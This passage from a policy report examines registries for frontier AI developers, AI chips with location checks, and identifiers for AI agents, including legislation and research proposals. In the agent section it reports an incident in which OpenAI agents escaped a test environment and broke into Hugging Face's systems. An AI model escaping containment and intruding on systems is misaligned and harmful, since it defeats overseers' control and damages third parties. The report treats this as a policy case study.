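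The danger of leaks depends on what a registry holds. New York's disclosure statements contain little that a rival or a spy would value. The summaries of internal risks are more sensitive, so the act exempts them from the state's freedom of information law and limits access to authorised staff. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would be a more attractive target because it would hold details of training, security and dangerous capabilities in one place. They leave out the locations of hardware partly because of the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which affected 22.1 million records. Leaving out information reduces the damage from a leak but also leaves officials less informed.

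New York's register has gone far in that direction, and it can be criticised for having almost no safety content. Officials could know every company on the list without knowing which one was about to release a dangerous model. The register's defenders can reply that it identifies who owes the more substantial documents and gives the state someone to contact in an emergency. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair defence of the act as a whole, including its published frameworks and risk reports. The register itself would still work better if each company had to list its frontier models and link to those documents. Customers could then check the model they are buying, and officials could see at once which reports were missing.

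Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Redactions limit what outsiders can learn, however well the register is organised.

### A stronger state law or a federal review

A follow-up law, RAISE Act 2.0, has already been proposed. According to Spangler, Hochul said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". McKernon and colleagues had included mandatory off switches among the rules a model registry could support. Officials would have to know which models need a switch, who operates those models and whether anyone has tested the switch. A list of companies wouldn't include this information. A switch held by the developer also couldn't stop copies of a model that people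 had already downloaded.

New York could do some of the preparation without new legislation. Section 1429 lets DIGIT write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting requirements, including having companies send it their safety frameworks. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states that can't afford a specialist office, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

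The state is also building expertise. The attorney general's new unit will investigate violations and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) describes a separate research centre that will study whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to their models, so the centre may have to rely on public versions or voluntary cooperation.

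A federal review of models could demand such access and apply the same tests across the country. It would need notice well before release and time to test the model, neither of which New York's register provides. Unless Congress overrode the act, a company whose model had passed a federal review would still have to file its disclosure statement in New York because, as Davis Polk notes, the state's office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards only for reporting incidents.

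## Registries of AI chips and checks on where the chips are

A developer can keep the size of a training run secret, but it needs thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), to carry one out. Several researchers have proposed registering these chips so that officials would know who has enough of them to train a powerful model. In the United States, the idea has become tied to a more immediate problem, the continued smuggling of restricted chips into China.

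### Why chips suit registration

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power with the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. People can copy a dataset or an algorithm without the owner noticing, but a chip can be in only one place at a time. Officials can also count chips and measure how fast they work. A large collection of chips is hard to hide because it needs a big building and a lot of electricity.

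Few companies make the most advanced chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A registry could therefore record most AI chips with the help of a few companies, whereas California has to search for data brokers that haven't registered.

A registry that records chips at the factory can still list the wrong owner. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A registry could have recorded all of those chips under the front companies' names.

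### What the registry would record

Sastry and colleagues suggest giving each chip a unique identifier and requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report all transfers. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) includes a chip-owner directory in a larger system for verifying limits on training. Without the directory, a company could show inspectors some of its chips and train a forbidden model on the rest. Deric Cheng examined chip registration as a policy of its own in a 2024 report for Convergence Analysis.

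In outline, such a registry would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identifier that is hard to copy or remove, and enters it in the registry.
2. Whenever the chip changes hands, the seller and buyer report the new owner and location.
3. The owner reports chips that break or go for scrap.
4. Inspectors visit data centres and compare the chips there with the entries.

Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. Suppose a company has 10,000 registered chips, and 500 of them (5%) are no longer there. An inspector picks 60 entries at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 60 are present is:

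0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

The inspector would therefore find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If only 50 chips were missing, a sample of the same size would include one of them only about 26% of the time. The inspector has to use the registry to choose which chips to check, because a company that chose them itself could show only the ones it still had.

No government or international body is known to run a comprehensive registry of AI chips. Manufacturers and sellers keep their own records, and governments hold information about the exports they license. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

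### How the records go wrong

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET explained to Tavenner that American companies design most of these chips but have them made abroad, and often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on the way.

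Each sale is a chance for the record to go wrong. If a chip changes hands four times and companies correctly report 95% of transfers, the share of chips with a complete history is:

0.95^4 ≈ 0.81

Even with such diligent reporting, almost a fifth of the histories would contain an error. Many of these would be harmless mistakes, but smugglers have the strongest reason not to report, so the chips that matter most would be among the most likely to have false entries. A tamper-evident log would not reveal an unreported move, since it only shows whether someone has changed an entry.

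The known smuggling cases vary widely. AI Frontiers cites news reports of a market vendor in Shenzhen arranging a shipment worth over $100 million, and of more than 8,000 chips reaching Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, used trade and procurement records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China. It found purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and a $4.6 billion importer already under American scrutiny. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

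### Estimating what nobody has seen

Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is as much computing power as one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they start with known cases. Indictments by the US Department of Justice and investigations by journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have used statistical models to estimate the total, including undetected smuggling.

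The answer depends heavily on how much has gone undetected. Feldgoise points out that it makes a big difference whether the hidden share is 50% or 90%. To see how big, suppose investigators knew of 50,000 smuggled chips, a number chosen only for illustration:

50,000 / (1 − 0.5) = 100,000

50,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 500,000

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips differ by a factor of five, even when they are based on the same evidence. More prosecutions would raise the number known to have been smuggled, but they could mean either that smuggling had grown or that investigators had become better at finding it.

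The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled in 2024. Subtracting this from the two-year figure would leave more than 310,000 for 2025, but the two estimates may count different chips or make different assumptions, so this isn't good evidence that smuggling more than doubled. The evidence shows that smuggling is large and has continued for years, but it can't show whether a new policy has reduced the total by, say, a fifth.

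A registry with working location checks would also let researchers count the chips that had left their approved locations, instead of guessing from a few criminal cases.

### Five ways to check a location

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough assessment so far of how officials could check where chips are. It evaluates methods on four criteria. A method should be accurate enough to be useful, secure against deception, repeatable, and verifiable, meaning that officials need not take the owner's word for the result.

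| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware in for examination | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software reports which chips are installed | No |
| Geolocation | Satellites, network connections or signal delays indicate the position | Only with signal delays |

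All the methods that failed fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Ping-based location verification was the version of geolocation that passed. In this method, a trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare pings with physical inspections, calculating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it should detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. Pings also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, since inspectors have to travel to every site. CSET still recommends a small number of inspections alongside the pings, mainly to follow up on suspicious results.

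Running ten million scenarios is a good test of whether the result depends on particular prices or smuggling rates. It is a weaker test of the model itself, because more runs won't correct the model if it omits something important about how smugglers behave. The comparison also shows only that pings are better value than inspections. Whether either is worth the money depends on how much smuggling the checks would prevent, and Feldgoise calls the amount they would deter "unknowable".

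CSET concludes that location checks would cost a "feasible but non-trivial" amount, give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the checks have serious shortcomings, which it thinks the public debate has neglected.

### What a quick reply proves

The physics behind the ping is simple. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip can't be far away. The signal has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

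distance = speed × reply time / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, or 0.010 seconds, the chip is at most this far away along the cable:

200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km

Part of the route might not be fibre, however. In a vacuum, light travels at about 300,000 km per second, which gives a limit that holds for any technology:

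300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km

For example, if a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply is weaker evidence of where a chip is. Cables rarely run in a straight line, networks get busy and equipment takes time to respond, so a chip seems farther away than it is. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds might come from another country or from a nearby building with a poor connection. Officials can treat a quick reply as good evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one only as a reason to investigate. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be broken, unplugged or in storage.

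Several landmarks can narrow down a chip's position, because the chip must lie within the limit set by each one. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles (32 km) for accuracy at best. In fibre, an error of that size corresponds to only a third of a millisecond of delay. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait, or to identify a building.

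The server must also verify that the right chip replied. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a think tank that helped develop the idea, stresses that the method has to work even when owners have strong reasons to defeat it. Each chip therefore needs an identity that other hardware can't imitate, much as a website needs a certificate.

A ping shows roughly where a chip is, and a registry records where it should be. Both are needed to tell whether a chip is in the wrong place. IAPS therefore pairs location checks with a central chip registry. CSET recommends that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, should know each chip's intended location even after several sales. Otherwise the first buyer might stop checking on a chip after selling it, and the second buyer might never start.

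### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS explains that the original version required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main provision would make the Commerce Department require, within a year of enactment, a mechanism on exported chips that allows "reliable verification" of whether they have gone to forbidden destinations. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that are feasible at the time (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

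The department could choose from several mechanisms, including pings, periodic inspections and statements by the companies. The act might therefore produce an automatic check on every chip or little more than extra paperwork. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, as good inspections of nuclear sites are. This criticism is sensible, and the department could address it in its rules.

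None of these options requires a central list of chips and owners. If the department chose pings and let each exporter keep its own records, the United States would have location checks without a registry, an arrangement CSET advises against.

As of December 5, the act was not yet law but was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include three chip bills, and that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3. Leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good.

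Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The United States still allows some sales of the previous generation, case by case. A registry would therefore have to record which chips are licensed to be in China, and officials would have to update it whenever the rules changed.

### What Nvidia says and what it has done

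The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, came out against the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the account.

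Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has described the conversation publicly. But his account is plausible, because Nvidia has since made some customers use a tool that does part of the job. The association's objection may also be partly right, because measuring the delay to a chip whose owner cooperates is much easier than running a worldwide system that determined smugglers can't fool.

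Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use the tool, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites after delivery. It has not given a start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

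The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. The two sets of chips probably overlap very little, since customers who install a tracking tool voluntarily are unlikely to be smugglers. The new requirement could change this if Nvidia enforces it.

Nvidia has a lot of leverage because customers want more chips than it can supply. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds who their customers are before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment. A neocloud that refuses may get no chips, so Nvidia can act as a gatekeeper, as the medical journals did. Nvidia has less power over chips it has already sold, even though those are the ones that go missing.

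Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the sales it would have to refuse. To avoid this, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and collect the reports.

### Surveillance, sabotage and trade

Companies outside the United States may not want their supplier, or the American government, to know where their chips are. The Center for AI Safety replies that under the Chip Security Act the location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a device from the 1990s that let the American government decrypt private communications, because a location check doesn't require access to the data on a chip.

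These assurances are harder to give for the central system that CSET recommends, which works better because one body knows where every chip should be. If BIS were that body, it would have much of the information that the Center for AI Safety says would stay with companies. A trusted third party could instead hold the list and tell officials only about mismatches.

A list of the world's most valuable data centres would also attract thieves, spies and saboteurs. The designers of one model registry left out hardware locations for this reason, but a chip registry needs them. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues that the act would create new opportunities for attackers, and criticises Congress for adding it to the defence bill with little debate. The risk depends on the design. A system that only measures delays gives an intruder less to exploit than one that can send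 commands to chips.

Some proposals go beyond checking location. IAPS mentions that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, if the chips had additional mechanisms. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Foreign customers who worry that location checks will lead to further controls can point to these proposals. Explicitly banning remote shutdown in the act would reassure them but rule out the strongest form of enforcement.

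*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's government objected to the bills on other grounds in July, when Congress moved to put them into the defence bill. Buyers in friendly countries matter more to a registry, because it would cover a smaller share of the world's chips if tracking drove them to suppliers outside the system. These buyers have few alternatives for now. The Center for AI Safety puts Huawei's output at only 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for a single Nvidia model. But as more countries learn to make good chips, a registry based on American law would contain fewer chips.

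Sastry and colleagues warn that careless regulation of computing could harm privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power. Limiting a registry to data-centre chips and restricting who may read it would reduce the risks to privacy and the economy. These limits would do less to prevent the concentration of power, since whoever controls the registry could still use it against commercial or political rivals.

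### Rented chips and what they compute

A chip can stay where its record says it is and still serve someone the export rules are supposed to exclude. At the December hearing, Scott mentioned reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and a location check would give the same result in both cases.

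IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things that officials may want to verify: where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A chip registry is good at recording where a chip is and can help show who uses it by identifying the owner. To find out who rents the chips, officials need the owner's customer records.

The United States has begun to regulate renting directly. Under a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a score based on a chip's speed and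 the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

A registry could help enforce this rule by showing which data centres have 760 such chips. BIS could then ask their owners for customer lists. It would still have to identify each customer's ultimate parent company, because the rule depends on where that company is headquartered, and a local subsidiary's name may not reveal its parent.

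Checking what a chip computes is even harder than checking where it is. In Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched it, without watching every calculation. They would use the registry to decide which chips to examine. The scheme would require hardware or software that chips generally lack today, and access to some of a developer's most closely guarded work.

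### Models that need fewer chips

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, smuggling and the growing usefulness of small models have already undermined chips as a permanent chokepoint. The sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated shows how quickly this could affect a registry. If a training run takes 60,000 chips today, the number needed for an equally capable model after two years of such progress, with the same chips and the same training time, would be:

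60,000 / 6^2 ≈ 1,700 chips

Few organisations own 60,000 advanced chips, so officials could ask each one what it is doing with them. Far more own 1,700, including ordinary cloud companies and universities, and most of these have no plans to train anything dangerous. Lowering the registry's threshold to include them would give inspectors many more harmless data centres to visit.

The largest developers benefit from better algorithms too, and they still want as many chips as they can get. A chip registry could therefore remain a good guide to who can train the most powerful current models. It would be a much poorer guide to who can match models from two years earlier, and would reveal almost nothing about people who download a finished model and run it on a few chips of their own.

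## Registries and identifiers for AI agents

A chip registry can show who owns a data centre, but not who is responsible for the AI agents running in it. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). More often, an agent sends a hotel a booking or asks a bank to move money, and the business has to decide whether to deal with software that might be working for a customer or for a thief.

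Agents often give no sign of who runs them. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. The developers of only seven publish the stable names and internet addresses that websites need to recognise them, and six agents use labels that resemble an ordinary Chrome browser's. Even an honest label wouldn't help much, because anyone can copy it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a study of websites that treat agents differently from people, concludes that such labels remain a liability until agents can prove what they are.

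### What the registry would list

An agent identifier is a checkable label that ties a running agent to a responsible person or company. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that a unique identifier for each agent could link its actions to its user, its developer and the company that runs it. A registry could list any of several things, and a bank would learn something different from each.

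| What is registered | What a bank would learn | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which model the agent uses and how it did in tests | Who is running it |
| The running copy | Which copy made the request | Who answers for that copy, unless the entry names them |
| The operator | Which company or person runs the agent | Which of its agents acted, and for whom |
| The user's delegation | Which customer approved the task, and within what limits | Whether the agent will keep to the limits |

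Listing every running copy centrally would be a lot of work for little benefit. Suppose a company starts a million agents a day and each runs for five minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the number running at any moment is:

1,000,000 × 5 / 1,440 ≈ 3,500

The registry would need a million new entries a day to keep track of about 3,500 live agents. After a year it would hold 365 million entries, nearly all for agents that no longer exist. It is more practical to register the company once and let it issue identifiers to its own agents. Investigators would then depend on the company's records to learn which agent did what, so the company would have to keep those records after the agents had stopped.

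Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, also leave issuing identifiers to the company that runs the system. They give each instance, roughly one chat session with one user, its own identifier. Even regenerating an answer creates a new instance, because the two conversations can then diverge. The identifier could link to a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this one or that it created. If an agent started 20 others to make scam calls, police could follow those links back to it. A user could break the link, though, by copying text from one session into another by hand.

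### One booking, step by step

Suppose Maya asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room for up to $300. In a fully developed system, the booking might go like this.

| Step | What happens | Who has the power |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | The company running the assistant proves its identity to a registrar and submits a public key, which others use to check its signatures | The registrar can turn the company away |
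| 2. Credential | The registrar signs a statement that the key belongs to the company | The registrar can revoke the statement later |
| 3. Delegation | Maya approves the task, and the company gives her agent a short-lived credential with the $300 limit | Maya sets the limit, but the company writes the software that applies it |
| 4. Request | The agent signs its request and sends it to the hotel with both credentials | The company chooses how much to reveal about Maya |
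| 5. Check | The hotel's software checks the signatures, the expiry dates and whether anyone has revoked a credential | The hotel chooses which registrars to trust and how often to check |
| 6. Decision | The hotel accepts the booking, asks for more information or refuses | The hotel, unless the law makes it admit registered agents |

Parts of this already exist. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, which checks the signature on a web request against registered public keys, and a programme for signed agents at the internet company Cloudflare. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the Index that signed its requests. Its signature confirms which product sent the request, but the hotel would need other evidence that Maya had approved it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes sending each request with a delegation token that links the agent to the user's existing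 account without revealing the user's identity.

Chan and colleagues consider an attacker who could alter an identifier on its way to the hotel, forge one in the company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and signatures deal with the first two attacks. To prevent the third, the company has to bind each identifier to what its own agent sends. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the same agent may respond differently to the same instruction, so the hotel probably couldn't spot an impostor by its behaviour.

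Revocation only helps if the hotel learns of it in time. If the hotel updates its list of revoked credentials once a day, a thief could use a stolen one for up to a day. A credential that expires after ten minutes limits the damage without any list, but the agent has to keep getting new ones from the company.

The hotel also can't infer much from a valid credential about what the agent will do. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, so the hotel can't even be sure that an AI model is involved. This matters less for accountability, since the same company is responsible for the script.

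### Naming someone does not make them liable

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare agents with people and firms, which generally have to register with a state before they can use its courts. One option is to require every agent that makes a contract to have a registered person or organisation legally accountable for everything the agent does.

Courts seldom hold people liable for things they could not have foreseen or prevented. Someone who hires a human agent is also usually bound only by acts within the authority they gave or appeared to give. These limits are hard to apply to an AI agent told to "go make $1 million". Even if a registry correctly identified the user, a court could decide that the user was not responsible for fraud the agent committed along the way. Hadfield and Koh therefore expect that registration would need new liability rules.

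Some writers consider making agents legal persons, which could be sued in their own name and would need assets that a court could seize. *How to Count AIs* develops this idea into the "A-corp", a company run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. Each legally binding act of an A-corp would have to carry its digital certificate, so that the act could be traced to the owners, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The AI managing the company could give other agents limited permission to use the certificate.

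The A-corp is meant to give the AI managing it a reason to supervise its subordinate agents, as well as to help people find a human to sue. Agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. The company would hold both, and could lose them in a lawsuit if a subordinate acted recklessly. This argument seems plausible for an agent with long-term plans and nowhere else to get computing power. It is much weaker for an agent that runs for ten minutes, or one that can steal what it needs.

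*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the strictest of these systems, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent registry would list each AI system and tie it to a legally responsible person. Software would check every significant act against machine-readable contracts before allowing it, and escalate doubtful cases to a human. An agent that creates sub-agents could pass on only part of its authority, and each sub-agent would get a child entry that investigators could use to trace its acts even after it was gone.

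In this design, an operator can't vouch for its own agents, and organisations are supposed to admit only registered ones. If enough organisations took part, operators would have a strong reason to register their agents. But the paper leaves open who should govern the registry, and says its economic effects still need measuring. The checks would also require interpreting contracts correctly at the speed agents work, which is much harder than verifying a signature.

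Whoever runs a registry that records agents' past conduct also has to decide how long to keep the records. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. A lasting record lets others avoid bad partners, but it can also send all the business to a few agents with long, good records. Records are much less useful if agents' operators can start again under a new identifier or buy one with a good record.

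### Directories for finding agents

Many of the systems people call agent registries are directories, which help developers and other agents find an agent that can do a job. A directory can do this well without recording who could be sued over an agent's actions. The MCP Registry lists tools that agents can use, and the proposed Agent Name Service would work like the internet's system for looking up website names. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) compares the purposes of several protocols, including A2A, which helps decide which agent should handle a task. Six of the 30 agents in the Index support A2A.

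*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype directory that uses ideas from the registries programmers use to share software. Each agent has a signed description of its abilities, with links to evidence for them. A log that only allows additions records whether each agent is active, deprecated or revoked, and searches leave out revoked agents by default. Leaving them out protects people who are choosing an agent, but it does not stop copies that are already running.

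Removing an entry can also do harm. Pautsch and colleagues cite the "left-pad" incident, in which removing one trivial piece of code from a software registry disrupted thousands of projects. Carelessly revoking a base agent that many other agents depend on could have similar effects.

The best measurements of uptake concern ERC-8004, a set of public registries that record agents and reviews of them on blockchains. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registry entry on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to May 13. They also looked for groups of reviewers that seemed to be fake accounts acting together.

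| Blockchain | Registered agents | With a valid file | With a valid file and a live service | Reviewers flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29.3% | 3% | 73.5% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 83.3% | 4% | 59.2% |
| Base | 50,985 | 26.9% | 15% | 90.6% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 entries, or 7%, led to a working service. Many of the rest were placeholders created in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions produced 15,607 entries, nearly half of that blockchain's total, and 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the agents.

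The reviews were even less useful. The registry doesn't let owners review their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. When Xiong and colleagues removed the suspicious reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no reviews left.

The blockchain preserves all these entries. An entry's owner is just an account, which anyone can open, and each identity is a token that the owner can transfer to someone else. A bank that looked up an agent there would find an account number and some reviews, but not necessarily a person or company it could hold responsible.

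### Criminals, borrowed names and anonymous users

Criminals have little reason to register their agents under their own names, but a registry can still make their work harder if banks and phone companies require identifiers for risky requests. In the scam-call example, though, Chan and colleagues concede that police could often trace the caller's internet address instead, so the identifier might only save time. It would have helped Hugging Face even less, because the agents exploited vulnerabilities and did not need anyone to accept a credential.

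Operators can also lend their identities. Chan and colleagues think that many will hesitate, because a borrower's misconduct would damage the lender's record, but they compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors. A registered agent could buy something legally and hand it to an unregistered one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also warns that attackers could steal identifiers, or use them to target particular agents and their users. An innocent operator could be accused of a crime committed with a stolen identifier, so a matching identifier should not be enough to prove guilt.

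Some users, such as someone asking about an illness, have good reasons to stay anonymous. An identifier that an agent uses everywhere would let companies follow its user from site to site, as they do with cookies. The operator could issue a new identifier for every session and keep the user's name private, but then a website couldn't recognise an agent it had blocked the day before. The website would have to ask the operator to stop the user. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with identifiers in high-stakes settings, such as large payments, and say that agents without identifiers should still be able to use services.

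A central registrar could keep out a rival's agents or cut off an operator that a government dislikes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* prefers identifiers that agents or their owners generate with cryptography. These are unique without any central provider, so no registrar controls who gets one. But someone still has to certify which person or company is behind each identifier, and anyone dealing with the agent has to trust that certifier. Several competing certifiers would divide this power, though operators might then choose the least demanding one.

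### The AI AGENT Act and other plans

No American or European law appears to require AI agents as such to be registered. The closest thing is the AI AGENT Act, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers agents that shop, post or manage accounts for consumers on large platforms. It was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it.

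The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft published by Warner's office, would require agent providers to register with the FTC before their agents could use a special interface on any platform with more than 50 million American customers. Registration applies to the provider, so one entry could cover millions of copies of an agent. A person who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider, so a hobbyist would have the same duty to register as a large company.

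The *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary from Warner's office, describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". The draft bill would let the FTC accept a provider's own declaration that it meets the requirements, and would then give the FTC or an approved certifier up to 180 days to evaluate it. A dishonest provider might therefore get months of access before anyone checked its declaration closely. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke its duties to users, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. CyberScoop notes that the FTC could not bar platforms from using deregistered providers.

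The bill is meant to stop platforms from using security as an excuse to exclude competitors. A platform may refuse unregistered agents, but it must admit registered ones on fair terms. If it rejects a registered agent on security grounds, it must report its reasons to the FTC, and the agent's provider can appeal. Certifiers may not earn most of their revenue from a single platform or agent provider. The bill also requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or write standards for checking an agent's registration and revoking its permission in real time (DLA Piper, *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents*, 2026).

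Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill assumes agents will use the special interface and does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and acts as the user. The bill also does not specify who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never wanted, such as booking a far more expensive hotel.

A House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, calls for national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). A company could meet such standards with a private inventory of its agents.

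China is considering a broader system. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that several agencies issued guidelines in May. As translated by the news site Coinlive, the guidelines "explore the establishment of an intelligent agent registration platform" that would manage agents' digital identities and help people find agents and look up their developers. The guidelines don't require registration, but China's algorithm filing also began as a fairly light procedure and became much stricter in practice.

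### Could websites refuse unregistered agents?

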